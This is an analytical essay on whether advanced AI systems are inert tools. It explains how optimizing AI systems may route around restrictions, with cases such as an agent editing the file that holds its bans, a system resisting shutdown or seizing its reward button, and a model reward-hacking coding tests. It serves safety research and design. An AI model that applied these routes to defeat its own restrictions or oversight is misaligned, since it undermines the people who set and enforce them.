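# Whether advanced AI systems can be treated as inert tools

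## The argument that AI is not an inert tool

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool, like a hammer or a calculator. The comparison assumes that AI can be controlled in the same way. If a workshop owner bans one use of a hammer and enforces the ban, that use stops. But an AI system that searches for ways to reach a goal may respond to a restriction by finding another way to reach it. Suppose a company sets such a system to collect a rival's prices and then, on legal advice, blocks its access to the rival's website. The system may fetch old copies of the pages from an archive, get the prices from a reseller, or look for a flaw in the block.

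Whether AI is a tool is disputed. At Davos in January 2026, as The Christian Post reported, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called AI an agent and compared it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. Writing from the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) had already answered an earlier version of that claim in *AI is not an agent*, defending the view that AI is an advanced tool and should stay firmly under human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the tool view in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, arguing that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them and cannot make them docile just by wanting to. These positions conflict less directly than they seem to, because “AI is a tool” can mean several things.

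### Four claims in one sentence

The claim that AI is an inert tool can mean four different things. It can mean that AI is an artefact that people made, with no intentions of its own. It can mean that if people take away one of a system's uses, the system does nothing to replace it. It can mean that engineers can build capable AI that stays a tool. Or it can mean that the people who make and use a system should answer for what it does. Different evidence bears on each of these claims, and any of them can be true while another is false.

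The tool view has a good case about what AI is. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) places advanced AI systems among artefacts, which depend on natural materials (here silicon and electricity) and on human craft for their organisation. It also warns against treating them as simple artefacts with a single imposed end, since they consist of many nested layers. But even a simple artefact can behave in ways an inert tool would not. A chess program is a human product that few people credit with intentions, yet it plays its second-best move if its best is forbidden.

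Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, reports having written to Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information, that any computing machine is “just a tool (or a supertool)”. Shah accepted this as a statement about what AI is but thought that it might understate the practical stakes. He replied that a hammer does not reshape what its users believe they know or blur who is accountable. Shah attributed these effects to people deploying AI systems as if the systems had agency. He was not discussing systems that work around restrictions, so his reply does not support that further charge.

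The claim about design can hold even if many current systems fail the test of behaviour. Some researchers have proposed “tool AI”, capable AI that computes and advises but leaves action to people, and the proposal would have little point if every capable system were already inert. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide their thesis that AI is normal technology into a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They call AI a tool that “we can and should remain in control of”. These two claims, that we can and that we should, need separate support. Someone who expects AI systems to evade restrictions will doubt that we can remain in control, but has even more reason to insist that we should.

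Whether an AI system is inert is a separate question from who is responsible for its use. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes a "tool conception" of AI in government, under which officials use AI systems for set purposes and so keep the moral agency themselves. This arrangement does not require the software to be inert. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that American agency law already makes a principal directly liable for negligence in selecting, supervising or controlling an agent. That law was developed for human agents, who are not inert. Even when a program is inert, such as a scoring program that does nothing until an official runs it, it may be hard to say who should answer for a bad score if developers, data suppliers, procurers and overseers in several organisations all contributed to it.

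### Models, rewards and agents

The argument against the tool view concerns how AI systems behave under restriction, and explaining it requires a few machine learning terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the product of a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, defines an AI model as a computer program, often learned automatically from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. Most of today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets the weights.

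The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, such as passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. A model trained this way to produce text is a language model. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. One method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. The reward may come from human judgements of the outputs or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

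Reward, in the technical sense, is a score that the training algorithm uses to shift the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model need not want the reward or represent it, and a model in ordinary use may receive no reward at all. Training leaves the model disposed to produce the sort of output that scored well, which can differ from what the developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a case from early 2025, when Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked to write code that would pass certain tests, occasionally wrote code that returned the expected values without solving the general problem.

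Deployment means making a finished system available for use. The system is usually more than the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Deployment does not have to change a model's weights, but its behaviour can still vary a good deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a deployed language model with fixed weights can respond differently to new instructions, examples and observations, and that the surrounding software may store information for later. A system can therefore adapt to an obstacle without further training.

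A language-model agent is a language model inside software, which developers call scaffolding, that lets it act. The scaffolding gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run programs, and it calls the model repeatedly. Each time, the model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and produces the next action. The software carries out that action and adds the result to the record. If a restriction blocks an action, the error message goes into the record too, so the model produces its next action with more information about which routes are open. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that deployment of such agents increased sharply in 2025, with rising levels of autonomy.

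*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of agents in software engineering, distinguishes the technical term “agent” from the philosophical notion, which concerns intentional action and its causes in an agent's mental states. Margaryan uses the philosophical notion when she denies that AI is an agent, so an engineer can sell “AI agents” in the technical sense without contradicting her.

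### The premises

With these terms in hand, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A tool is inert. It acts only when someone uses it, and when a restriction blocks one of its uses, it loses that use and does nothing to replace it.
2. Some AI systems are optimizers. They select among options by how well the options score on some objective.
3. An optimizer that loses one strategy takes the best strategy left, and the best one left may be to defeat the restriction.
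4. Autonomy, evolution, ubiquity and interoperability enlarge the set of strategies left and make correction harder.

Conclusion: safeguards that assume inertness can fail for such systems.

The premise about tools defines them by their failure to replace a lost use. A washing machine runs for an hour with nobody near it and is still inert in this sense, though devices with feedback, such as the thermostat, are harder to place. Ordinary usage is looser. *AI may pursue goals*, on the introductory AI risk site AISafety.info, contrasts tools with agents, and its tools take broad directions from people and “cleverly fill in the details”. A system that can do this can probably fill in the details differently when one of them turns out to be unavailable, so it may count as a tool for AISafety.info and still fail the definition above. A defender of the tool view may call adaptive systems tools,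 as long as he does not then rely on their being inert.

The argument requires only that some AI systems be optimizers, which could be true in two ways. Developers may build the pursuit of a goal into the scaffolding, as they do with agents, or training may put it into the model. *How to Count AIs* takes the second view, saying that models trained extensively to achieve objectives “seem to internalize goal-pursuit itself”. Yudkowsky and Soares put it more strongly and expect AI systems to become more driven as training makes them more effective. The training algorithm is an optimizer, because it changes the weights to improve a score, but the model it produces may not be one, so a critic can fairly ask for evidence about the particular system.

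Most of the dispute should be about the third premise, which joins two ideas of unequal strength. One is that an optimizer moves to its next-best option, which is close to true by definition. AI safety researchers call the best option left after a ban the nearest unblocked strategy, and it is often a close variant of the banned one. The encyclopaedia-style entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose task is to make people happy. If its designers rule out giving people heroin, the AI's search will very likely find some other chemical or trick with much the same effect. The entry limits the point to rich domains, where nobody can list all the close variants of a banned option. In noughts and crosses, one can list every square, so a ban on the centre works as intended.

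The argument also claims that the next-best option may be to attack the restriction itself, which depends on what the system is able to choose. The chess program can choose only among legal moves. However strong it becomes, it can't rewrite the rules, so it replaces a forbidden move with another and leaves the ban alone. A language-model agent with a command line has many more options, which may include editing the file that contains the restriction. Whether it picks such an option depends on how that option scores against alternatives such as stopping to ask a person for help. This is why the premise uses the word “may”. Only observation of real systems can show how often they attack restrictions.

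The four properties in the last premise concern how long that list is and how hard repair is. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person choosing or approving each step, and people have fewer chances to notice a detour when a system has more of it. Evolution is change over time through retraining, stored memory or replacement by a new version, so a restriction that fitted last year's system may not fit this year's. Ubiquity is presence in many places at once, so a correction has to reach all of them. Interoperability is the ability to work through other software, services and agents using shared interfaces, each of which may offer a way round a block.

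Similar lists are common in writing about AI. In a 2004 account that *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) takes up, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders required an artificial agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Official definitions now include similar properties. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces “varying levels of autonomy” to the definition that the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, adopted in 2019, and finds that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 added that a system “may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment”. Floridi and Sanders did not list goal-directedness, but the argument depends on it, because a system can be autonomous, adaptable and present everywhere and still make no effort to replace a use that someone has blocked. The four properties therefore affect only how often such safeguards fail and how much damage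 results. The premises about tools and optimizers already imply that the safeguards can fail. Sienicki and Sienicki qualify their own list, which includes autonomy, access and persistence, by noting that a long-running process may remain tightly constrained, while one brief action can have lasting consequences.

The conclusion applies to safeguards that block one route to harm and are then assumed to be sufficient. In Sienicki and Sienicki's example, read-only access to a database prevents an AI system from modifying it directly, which is a real gain. But the same harm may still occur if people act on the system's output or if the output passes to another system with wider permissions. An engineer who thinks of the AI as inert will stop at the read-only setting, while one who thinks of it as an optimizer will also check where the output goes.

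The argument does not assume that AI is conscious or malicious. Sienicki and Sienicki, who analyse how AI might contribute to human extinction, state that even catastrophic risk does not require consciousness, hostility or an intention to harm. When an option is blocked, a search procedure moves to the next one because it now has the highest score, which requires no hostility. Harari's image of a knife that decides whether to commit murder makes this easy to forget. Even if Margaryan is entirely right that machines lack forethought and intentionality, the company that blocked its rival's website could still find the archived prices in its files.

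## How a tool differs from an optimizer

Whether the first two premises hold depends on what counts as a tool or an optimizer. People use both words loosely enough that either side could win the argument by choosing a convenient definition, so it helps to apply a detailed account of each to particular machines.

### Five attributes of a tool

In *Just a metatool?*, Jon Dron calls something a tool if it has five attributes. It is an object, which can be a procedure or an idea. People use it, or designed it, for a purpose. It can extend the capabilities of an actor, who is usually human. The actor can use it to perform an organised action or a series of them. These actions change something other than the tool itself. A pebble is a tool when someone sharpens a knife with it, but not when it reinforces concrete.

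Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has most of these attributes. According to Dron it lacks the fourth, because the system, not the user, organises the work. He calls a dish sponge a tool but a dishwasher an appliance, because the machine does all the washing once someone has loaded it. A sheepdog isn't a tool either, though the shepherd's commands are. Similarly, Dron thinks the prompts people type are tools and the AI that responds to them is something else. Because the AI also uses tools, such as programming languages and web crawlers, he suggests calling it a "metatool". He offers all this tentatively, and adds that generative AI acts on its users' intentions and has none of its own.

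Dron's test does not quite separate inert tools from optimizers. A dishwasher fails it and is still inert, because if its spray arm jams, the dishes stay dirty. Failing the fourth attribute shows that some of the work has moved from the person to the machine. It does not show whether the machine will find another method when one is blocked, although a system that organises its own actions is at least in a position to reorganise them. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) also take a middle position in *Transforming Agency*. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks" with no autonomous agency, yet they think people who work with it form a closer partnership than people have had with any earlier technology.

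### Three accounts of an optimizer

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if it is disturbed on the way. His simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and measures the error as (x² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is right. At each step it calculates the slope of the error, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of that from x. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at about 1.414. Overwriting a value in a web server's memory in the middle of a request will probably crash the server or produce a wrong answer.

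The program can't recover from every number, although Flint suggests that it can. With the code he gives, a guess of −1 settles at −1.414, and a guess of 100 leads to larger and larger numbers. This fits his more general remark that every basin has an edge.

A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, whereas a satellite isn't one because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. A barrier halfway down the valley will stop the ball. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, and a sufficiently intelligent robot will move the ball over the barrier. He concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A simple obstacle can therefore stop some optimizers, as the barrier stops the ball. To predict that an AI system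 will get around a ban, one has to know both that it optimizes and that bans are among the disturbances it can absorb.

Flint looks at whole physical systems and does not ask what goes on inside the machine. *Two senses of “optimizer”*, an online post, points out that people use the word in two ways. A computer that solves optimization problems is an optimizer because it searches for the best answer, while a human is one because human actions push the surroundings in a certain direction. A system can be an optimizer in one sense but not the other. A linear-program solver, which finds the best values for a set of quantities within fixed limits, searches but does not steer anything outside itself. A simple reinforcement learning agent, which looks up its actions in a table of learned values, comes to steer its environment without running any search inside.

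The post argues that a powerful search does not by itself choose outputs for their effect on the world, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom conflates the two in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines software that manages its own search so cleverly that its plan begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating people who might interrupt it. The post compares a computer that solves linear programs very quickly with one that also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first might even be the better solver.

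Some readers thought that this distinction does not always hold. One argued that every search runs on a physical machine and so always acts on its surroundings. Another answered that running a computer inevitably changes its surroundings, but that steering them means systematically bringing about a particular state. That answer seems right. More seriously, one reader noted that a training procedure can modify a system from outside, turning one that only searches into one that steers. Developers reward models for completing tasks, so this could happen without anyone intending it. The second premise is easy to satisfy if a search is enough, but the predicted trouble requires a system that steers.

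*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

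In their worked example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slides into the opposite one with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenters make the ice worse, so that the mouse reaches the square it chose only a quarter of the time, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned about the ice will then choose left in order to slide right.

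The same method can reveal the mouse's goal. If the experimenters arrange things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. This helps anyone planning a ban, because a system's goal determines what it would substitute for the banned action. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change. Real systems often won't, and one that fails the test may just have failed to detect the change.

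None of these accounts has settled how to define optimization. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research group's wiki, lists finding an exact definition as one of the group's core research problems.

### From the hammer to the agent

Dron, Flint, and Kenton et al. discuss only a few of the seven systems below, so most of the answers apply their tests to new cases.

| System | Does a person organise the work? | Does it run a search? | Does it correct disturbances in the world? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? |
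|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Calculator | Partly | For some sums | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes, in temperature | No, unless its designers count as part of it |
| Chess program | No | Usually | Only on the board | Yes, if it works from the rules |
| Route planner | Partly | Yes | Only if someone follows its routes | Yes, if someone updates its map |
| Language model answering one question | No | Unclear | No | Only if the question mentions the change |
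| The same model in a loop with software | No | Yes, by repeated attempts | Yes, where its software reaches | Yes, if it observes the change |

A system that runs a search won't necessarily resist interference. A calculator that finds square roots by repeated correction, much as Flint's program does, contains an optimizer. But if someone disables the square root key, the calculator does nothing about it, because it searches only among numbers, none of which would restore the key.

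Writers have disagreed for decades about whether a thermostat is an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, report the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is the simplest artefact one can sensibly describe as having a goal. They explain that it is a borderline case because "if the temperature is too low, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple ways to predict its behaviour. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) denies that it is an agent because it only compares the current temperature with the setting. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly argues that the thermostat has no model of what its actions lead to. Its designers relied on the physics of heating and built in the right response.

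Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the device on whenever the room gets cold. It therefore fails their test, but the thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that such relativity is unavoidable, since the verdict on any system depends on where one draws its boundary and what goal one assigns to it. Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this about their own method. But the choice of boundary does not make the question about bans arbitrary. If someone shuts the radiator valve, the thermostat only keeps signalling for heat. Anyone who includes a heating engineer in the system will get a different answer, because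 the engineer can open the valve.

A chess program is much better than a thermostat at steering towards a goal, but only within chess. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Whatever its opponent plays, it keeps working towards a win from the new position. It may not need to search. Orseau and colleagues mention a neural network inside AlphaGo, the program that learned the board game Go, which plays at a high level without looking ahead. A full mechanical description of that network would be a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. If someone changed the rules, a program that searches using the rules it receives would choose different moves, while a network with fixed weights would keep playing the old game until someone retrained it. This is why Kenton and colleagues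 say that a policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is.

Whether a route planner is just a tool depends on what happens to its output. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a robot taxi that scores possible routes by time, cost and comfort and takes the best. A planner on a phone may do exactly the same scoring, so an engineer who inspected only the search algorithm couldn't tell which of the two it belonged to. But the phone only shows the route on a map, and a person does the driving. A participant in the discussion of *Two senses of “optimizer”* raised a similar case, a very powerful solver that finds plans for the real world but does not carry them out. The person who replied was inclined to treat it as a mere solver, but wasn't sure.

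Language models raise the same problem. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says that a model that keeps no memory between uses is not an agent, because it doesn't pursue goals from one interaction to the next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* agrees that a model that has only learned to imitate human text is not an agent, but holds that later training typically makes it goal-directed. Both could be right, since a model may have learned to prefer certain kinds of answer and still do nothing once it has answered. If someone asks how to get a file past an office firewall, the model may suggest three methods. If all three fail, it won't suggest a fourth unless the person asks again.

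In a loop, the model sees that its earlier attempts failed and tries another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, uses this feedback to distinguish agents from single calls to a model and from fixed scripts that continue regardless of the results. Developers sometimes tell the model in plain English to look for alternatives. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) gives an agent that plays DiscoveryWorld, a game about scientific discovery, the instruction "If the last action failed, change strategy." The weights can be identical in the loop and in the single answer, so examining the model alone can't settle whether it is inert.

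### Three kinds of adaptation

Training adapts a language model by changing its weights. A system built on the model can also adapt through its context, which is the text it is currently working from, or through an external memory that lasts between sessions.

*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that stores what it learns in external memory, while its language model's weights stay the same. The agent works with business software in which changing one record can alter others, and it has to discover the rules. It changes a field, such as the quantity on an order, and looks for changes it did not make. If the total also changes, a rule probably links the two, and the agent writes that rule down. When the software's rules change, the agent can add, refine or retire its own. While experimenting, it meets the test of Kenton and colleagues, because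 different effects lead it to different rules and so to different answers. Once it moves on to answering questions, it can no longer experiment, so it would probably miss any later change in the software.

A thermostat responds to a cold room by switching on the heat, but it doesn't adapt, because its rule stays the same. Adapting to a change takes much more than responding to one, and neither is enough to show that a system will look for a way around a ban.

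A system can adapt through its context, its external memory or its weights, and how it adapts affects how people can correct it. Starting a new session clears the context. External memory survives the session, but people can usually read it and delete what they don't like. A change to the weights affects every later use of the model, and nobody can tell what changed by reading the numbers. A company that freezes a model's weights after approving it prevents only this last kind of adaptation, so the system can still adapt through its context and external memory.

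### Whether the search sits in the user

A defender of the tool view might object that tools have never been inert when someone is using them. If a site manager bans hammers, a carpenter can drive the nail with a stone, so a carpenter with tools can get round a ban as readily as any AI agent.

Flint's account gives this objection some support. In one of his examples, a team of builders is sealed in a chamber with their materials. If someone removes a wall during the night, the team rebuilds it in the morning, and the whole chamber counts as the optimizing system. Flint also warns that many systems have no separate part that does the optimizing. A person can't earn money without a liver, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimizer of bank balances. He allows, however, that some systems do divide clearly, such as a robot that moves a vase. The carpenter and the hammer also divide clearly,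 because a carpenter who loses the hammer looks for something else to hit the nail with, while the hammer does nothing without the carpenter.

So the carpenter does the searching, which is good because other people can influence him. The site manager can explain the reason for the ban, and the carpenter may agree. If he does not, an employer can dismiss him and a court can fine him. But when somebody gives an AI agent a task and goes to lunch, the agent keeps searching for a way round an obstacle without its user, who may have no idea what it is trying. Although the user is still subject to the law, persuading the user to respect the ban does not affect the search already under way.

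Some cases fall between a tool and an optimizer. An office worker who goes back to a chatbot for another idea after each failure is doing part of the search herself, and she can still respond to a good reason to stop. Barandiaran and Almendros have this kind of partnership in mind. Dron's remark that AI acts on its users' intentions also applies here, since the aim is hers even when the method is not. As she hands more of the steps to the machine, she has less control over the search.

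### AI as only software

Another objection is that AI is only software that executes instructions. This is true of the mechanism, and it has some force against people who talk as if the machine had a will. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) observes that a language model's training and input determine its response, apart from some randomness that supplies no objective. When a model deceives someone, the objective behind the deception may have come entirely from outside the model, for instance from its instructions. The paper's experiments could not show that a deceptive objective belonged to the model itself, and according to the paper, no other known experiments have shown this.

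But the objection doesn't settle how software will respond to a ban. Flint's square root program and the web server both execute instructions on the same kind of computer. If someone changes a variable while they are running, the web server will probably fail and the square root program will correct the change. It also doesn't matter where the objective came from. The DiscoveryWorld agent looks for another way when an action is blocked because it is following the instruction to change strategy after a failure.

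## Why an optimizer changes strategy when it is constrained

An optimizer can change strategy when something blocks it, even without an instruction like the one the DiscoveryWorld agent had. How much trouble this causes depends on the best strategy still available.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose task is to make people happy. While the system is weak, it tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it can consider more plans, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts planning research into a drug that isn't on the list. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans a separate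 machine to do it, and later plans to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After a penalty for persuading people to use drugs, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish and the problem seems solved. But it keeps improving until it can stop the programmers from editing it, and then it finds the option of altering people's brains so that they produce huge amounts of their own opiates.

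In each round, the system's objective is highest at some option X, which the programmers find unacceptable. They add a penalty P that covers X, and the best remaining option looks harmless. When the system's range of options next expands, the highest score moves to an option that closely resembles X but falls just outside P. This option scores well because it shares the property that made X score well. Good behaviour after a patch may therefore mean only that the system hasn't yet found the next variant.

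The pattern occurs only in a rich domain, as the earlier comparison with noughts and crosses showed, and only when the designers cannot state exactly what they want. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't have to keep patching a strong program's choice of moves. But if a poor early program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, banning that move might lead it to move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

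In a discussion below the entry, a reader named Paul objected that people are unlikely to build a system that maximises one thing minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because the design looks doomed from the start. The reply was that other designs, such as systems that seek people's approval, would probably also end up maximising something over a rich set of options. Paul may well be right about how developers will write objectives, but many bans are added one at a time, as problems come up, by people who had no part in the design, like the company that blocked its system's access to a rival's website.

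### Adding patches or learning from them

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong considers whether a system could learn from its patches instead of just obeying them. In his example, a cleaning robot hurries through its work and breaks a white vase, so its owners add a patch forbidding it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the list of patches grows. Armstrong suggests treating the patches as examples from which the robot should infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. More ambitiously, a system might start from rules such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" and work out that it shouldn't imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether enough examples would let a system make that inference, or whether it would learn to manipulate the person supplying them. In a later comment, he wrote that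 he no longer really agreed with the post.

His readers disagreed about what such a system would learn. One argued that neural networks tend to find the simplest rule that fits their data, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation is that rewards come from the button, and a system that learns this has a reason to take control of it. A third compared the robot to a boy whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase in the family shop, and who doesn't conclude from this that he may break the others.

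A language model that has read a great deal of human writing would probably draw the same conclusion as the boy, which would prevent it from misunderstanding the ban. But a system can understand what a ban is for and still score higher by getting around it.

Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval war game whose rules required each side to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swap down, but their changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a fleet stay agile by having damaged ships sink themselves. Eurisko found substitutes for the tactic it had lost, but it never interfered with the rules, because it could only choose fleets and tactics.

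A ban can also leave open options that are useless rather than harmful. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa had a supervisor stop a simulated lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A lander that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground. They explain this using each policy's intervention rate, which is the chance of an intervention averaged over the actions the policy takes in each state, weighted by how often it takes them. If the supervisor steps in whenever the lander departs from what an expert would do, only the expert's policy has the lowest possible rate. But many policies share the lowest rate if the supervisor steps in for just one bad action in one situation, and most of them may be bad at landing.

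The lander did land when its training also kept it close to an earlier, imperfect policy. So when a ban leaves most options open, something else has to select among them. This supports the recommendation in *Nearest unblocked strategy* to have an AI system choose from approved kinds of plan, rather than from everything except a growing list of forbidden ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a news site has an AI system that writes headlines, predicts how many thousands of clicks each will get, and publishes the one with the highest score. Strategy A, falsely announcing an actor's death, scores 10. A close variant, A′, asking whether the actor has died, scores 9.8 and does almost as much harm. The editor wanted strategy B, an accurate headline, which scores 7.

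If the editor bans A, the system publishes A′ and loses only 0.2. If she bans both and the system can only choose headlines, it publishes B. Suppose it can also edit the file containing the bans, but loses a thousand clicks while doing so, which lowers its score by 1. Removing the ban on A and publishing A is then worth 10 − 1 = 9, more than the 7 it gets from B. The ban holds only if removing it lowers the score by more than 3, the difference between A and B. The harm to readers doesn't enter the calculation, because the system scores only clicks.

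Suppose an attempt to remove the ban succeeds with probability *p*, a failed attempt yields nothing, and making the attempt reduces the payoff by 1 either way. The attempt is then worth 10*p* − 1, which exceeds 7 only when *p* is greater than 0.8. This threshold depends heavily on what happens after a failure. If the system can still publish the accurate headline, the attempt is worth 10*p* + 7(1 − *p*) − 1, which beats B whenever *p* is greater than one third. If the editor responds to a failed attempt with a penalty of 10, *p* has to exceed 0.9. An editor who can't make the file any harder to edit can therefore still protect the ban by checking for failed attempts and acting on them.

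She can also protect the ban by improving the permitted option. If better reporting raises an accurate headline's score to 9.5, the system would gain 0.5 and lose 1 by removing the ban, so it leaves the ban in place.

### The price of a constraint

In economics and mathematics, the shadow price of a constraint is the rate at which an optimizer's best attainable score rises as the constraint loosens. Suppose a fishing boat makes a profit of 10*x* − *x*² thousand pounds from *x* tonnes of fish, with each extra tonne adding less because it is harder to catch and sell. Without a quota, the owner would catch 5 tonnes and make £25,000. A quota of 2 tonnes limits the profit to £16,000. The shadow price is then 10 − 2*x* = 6, or £6,000 a tonne. Raising the quota to 2.1 tonnes would add £590 to the profit, close to a tenth of £6,000.

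The shadow price falls as the quota rises, and it reaches zero at 5 tonnes, where the owner would stop even without a quota. Adding up the shadow price from 2 tonnes to 5 gives 9, the difference between 25 and 16. This is the most that a purely profit-seeking owner would pay to remove the quota. The gap of 3 between A and B is the same kind of quantity for a ban that is either fully in force or gone.

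A ban on something the system would never have done gives it no reason to interfere. A ban on its best strategies makes it achieve much less of its objective, and the size of that loss can change even if the wording of the ban doesn't. A more capable system may find better uses for a forbidden strategy, which increases the loss, and may also find the ban easier to remove. A restriction can therefore hold for years and then fail without anyone changing it.

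A high shadow price does not by itself make anything happen. Linear programming solvers routinely report the shadow prices of their limits along with the answer, but do nothing to loosen those limits. The boat's owner, by contrast, might bribe an inspector to get around one.

### Two arrows

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for whether a system could have a reason to interfere with something. The test uses a diagram that includes the system's decision, D, and its score, U, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on another item, X, if under every optimal policy it would matter to the score if the decision could influence X separately from everything else it influences. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when the arrows lead from D through X to U.

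Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is scored by clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may raise its score by making people more emotional and hence more predictable. The researchers remove the influence of changed opinions on the score by instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model, trained on users' original preferences, predicts for each post. The system then has no incentive to change users' opinions, but it still has an incentive to recommend posts they would like.

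For the headline system, X is the file of bans. An arrow runs from the decision to the file because the system can edit the file, and another runs from the file to the score because the bans determine which headlines the system can publish. Removing either arrow removes the incentive to edit the file. The chess program leaves the rules of chess alone because no arrow runs from its moves to the rules.

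An unbroken path shows only that an incentive is possible. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the diagram can't show how strong the incentive is, and people have to know which things affect which before they can draw it. The worked example does show the strength, because the gap and what the system gives up to remove the constraint determine whether interference is worthwhile. An incentive also differs from an intention, since a system may have an incentive to edit a file that it has never considered editing. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes the reasons for which an agent actually chose its policy from whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something.

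### When the ban holds

According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia about AI alignment, a system that reasons about consequences will resist being switched off "if not otherwise prevented". There are several ways to prevent this.

One fix is to include the constraint in the objective. If the headline system loses 5 points for removing a ban, then removing it and publishing A is worth 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, which is less than B is worth. But this penalty is another patch, because the system might leave the file alone and publish the false headline through a program that doesn't check the file. An objective that penalized misinforming readers would work better, because A would then score badly with or without a ban.

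A cleverer approach is to compensate the system for its loss. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) attributes the idea of such "compensatory rewards" to a proposal Armstrong made a year earlier. In the worked example, the editor could add a bonus to B whenever the ban is in force. Any bonus above 2 makes B worth more than the 9 available from removing the ban. A bonus of exactly 3 makes the system indifferent to whether it is banned from A. With a bonus above 3, it does better under the ban than without one, so it has a reason to misbehave until the editor imposes it. To set the bonus correctly, designers would have to know the gap in value between A and B quite accurately, which is hard outside an invented example.

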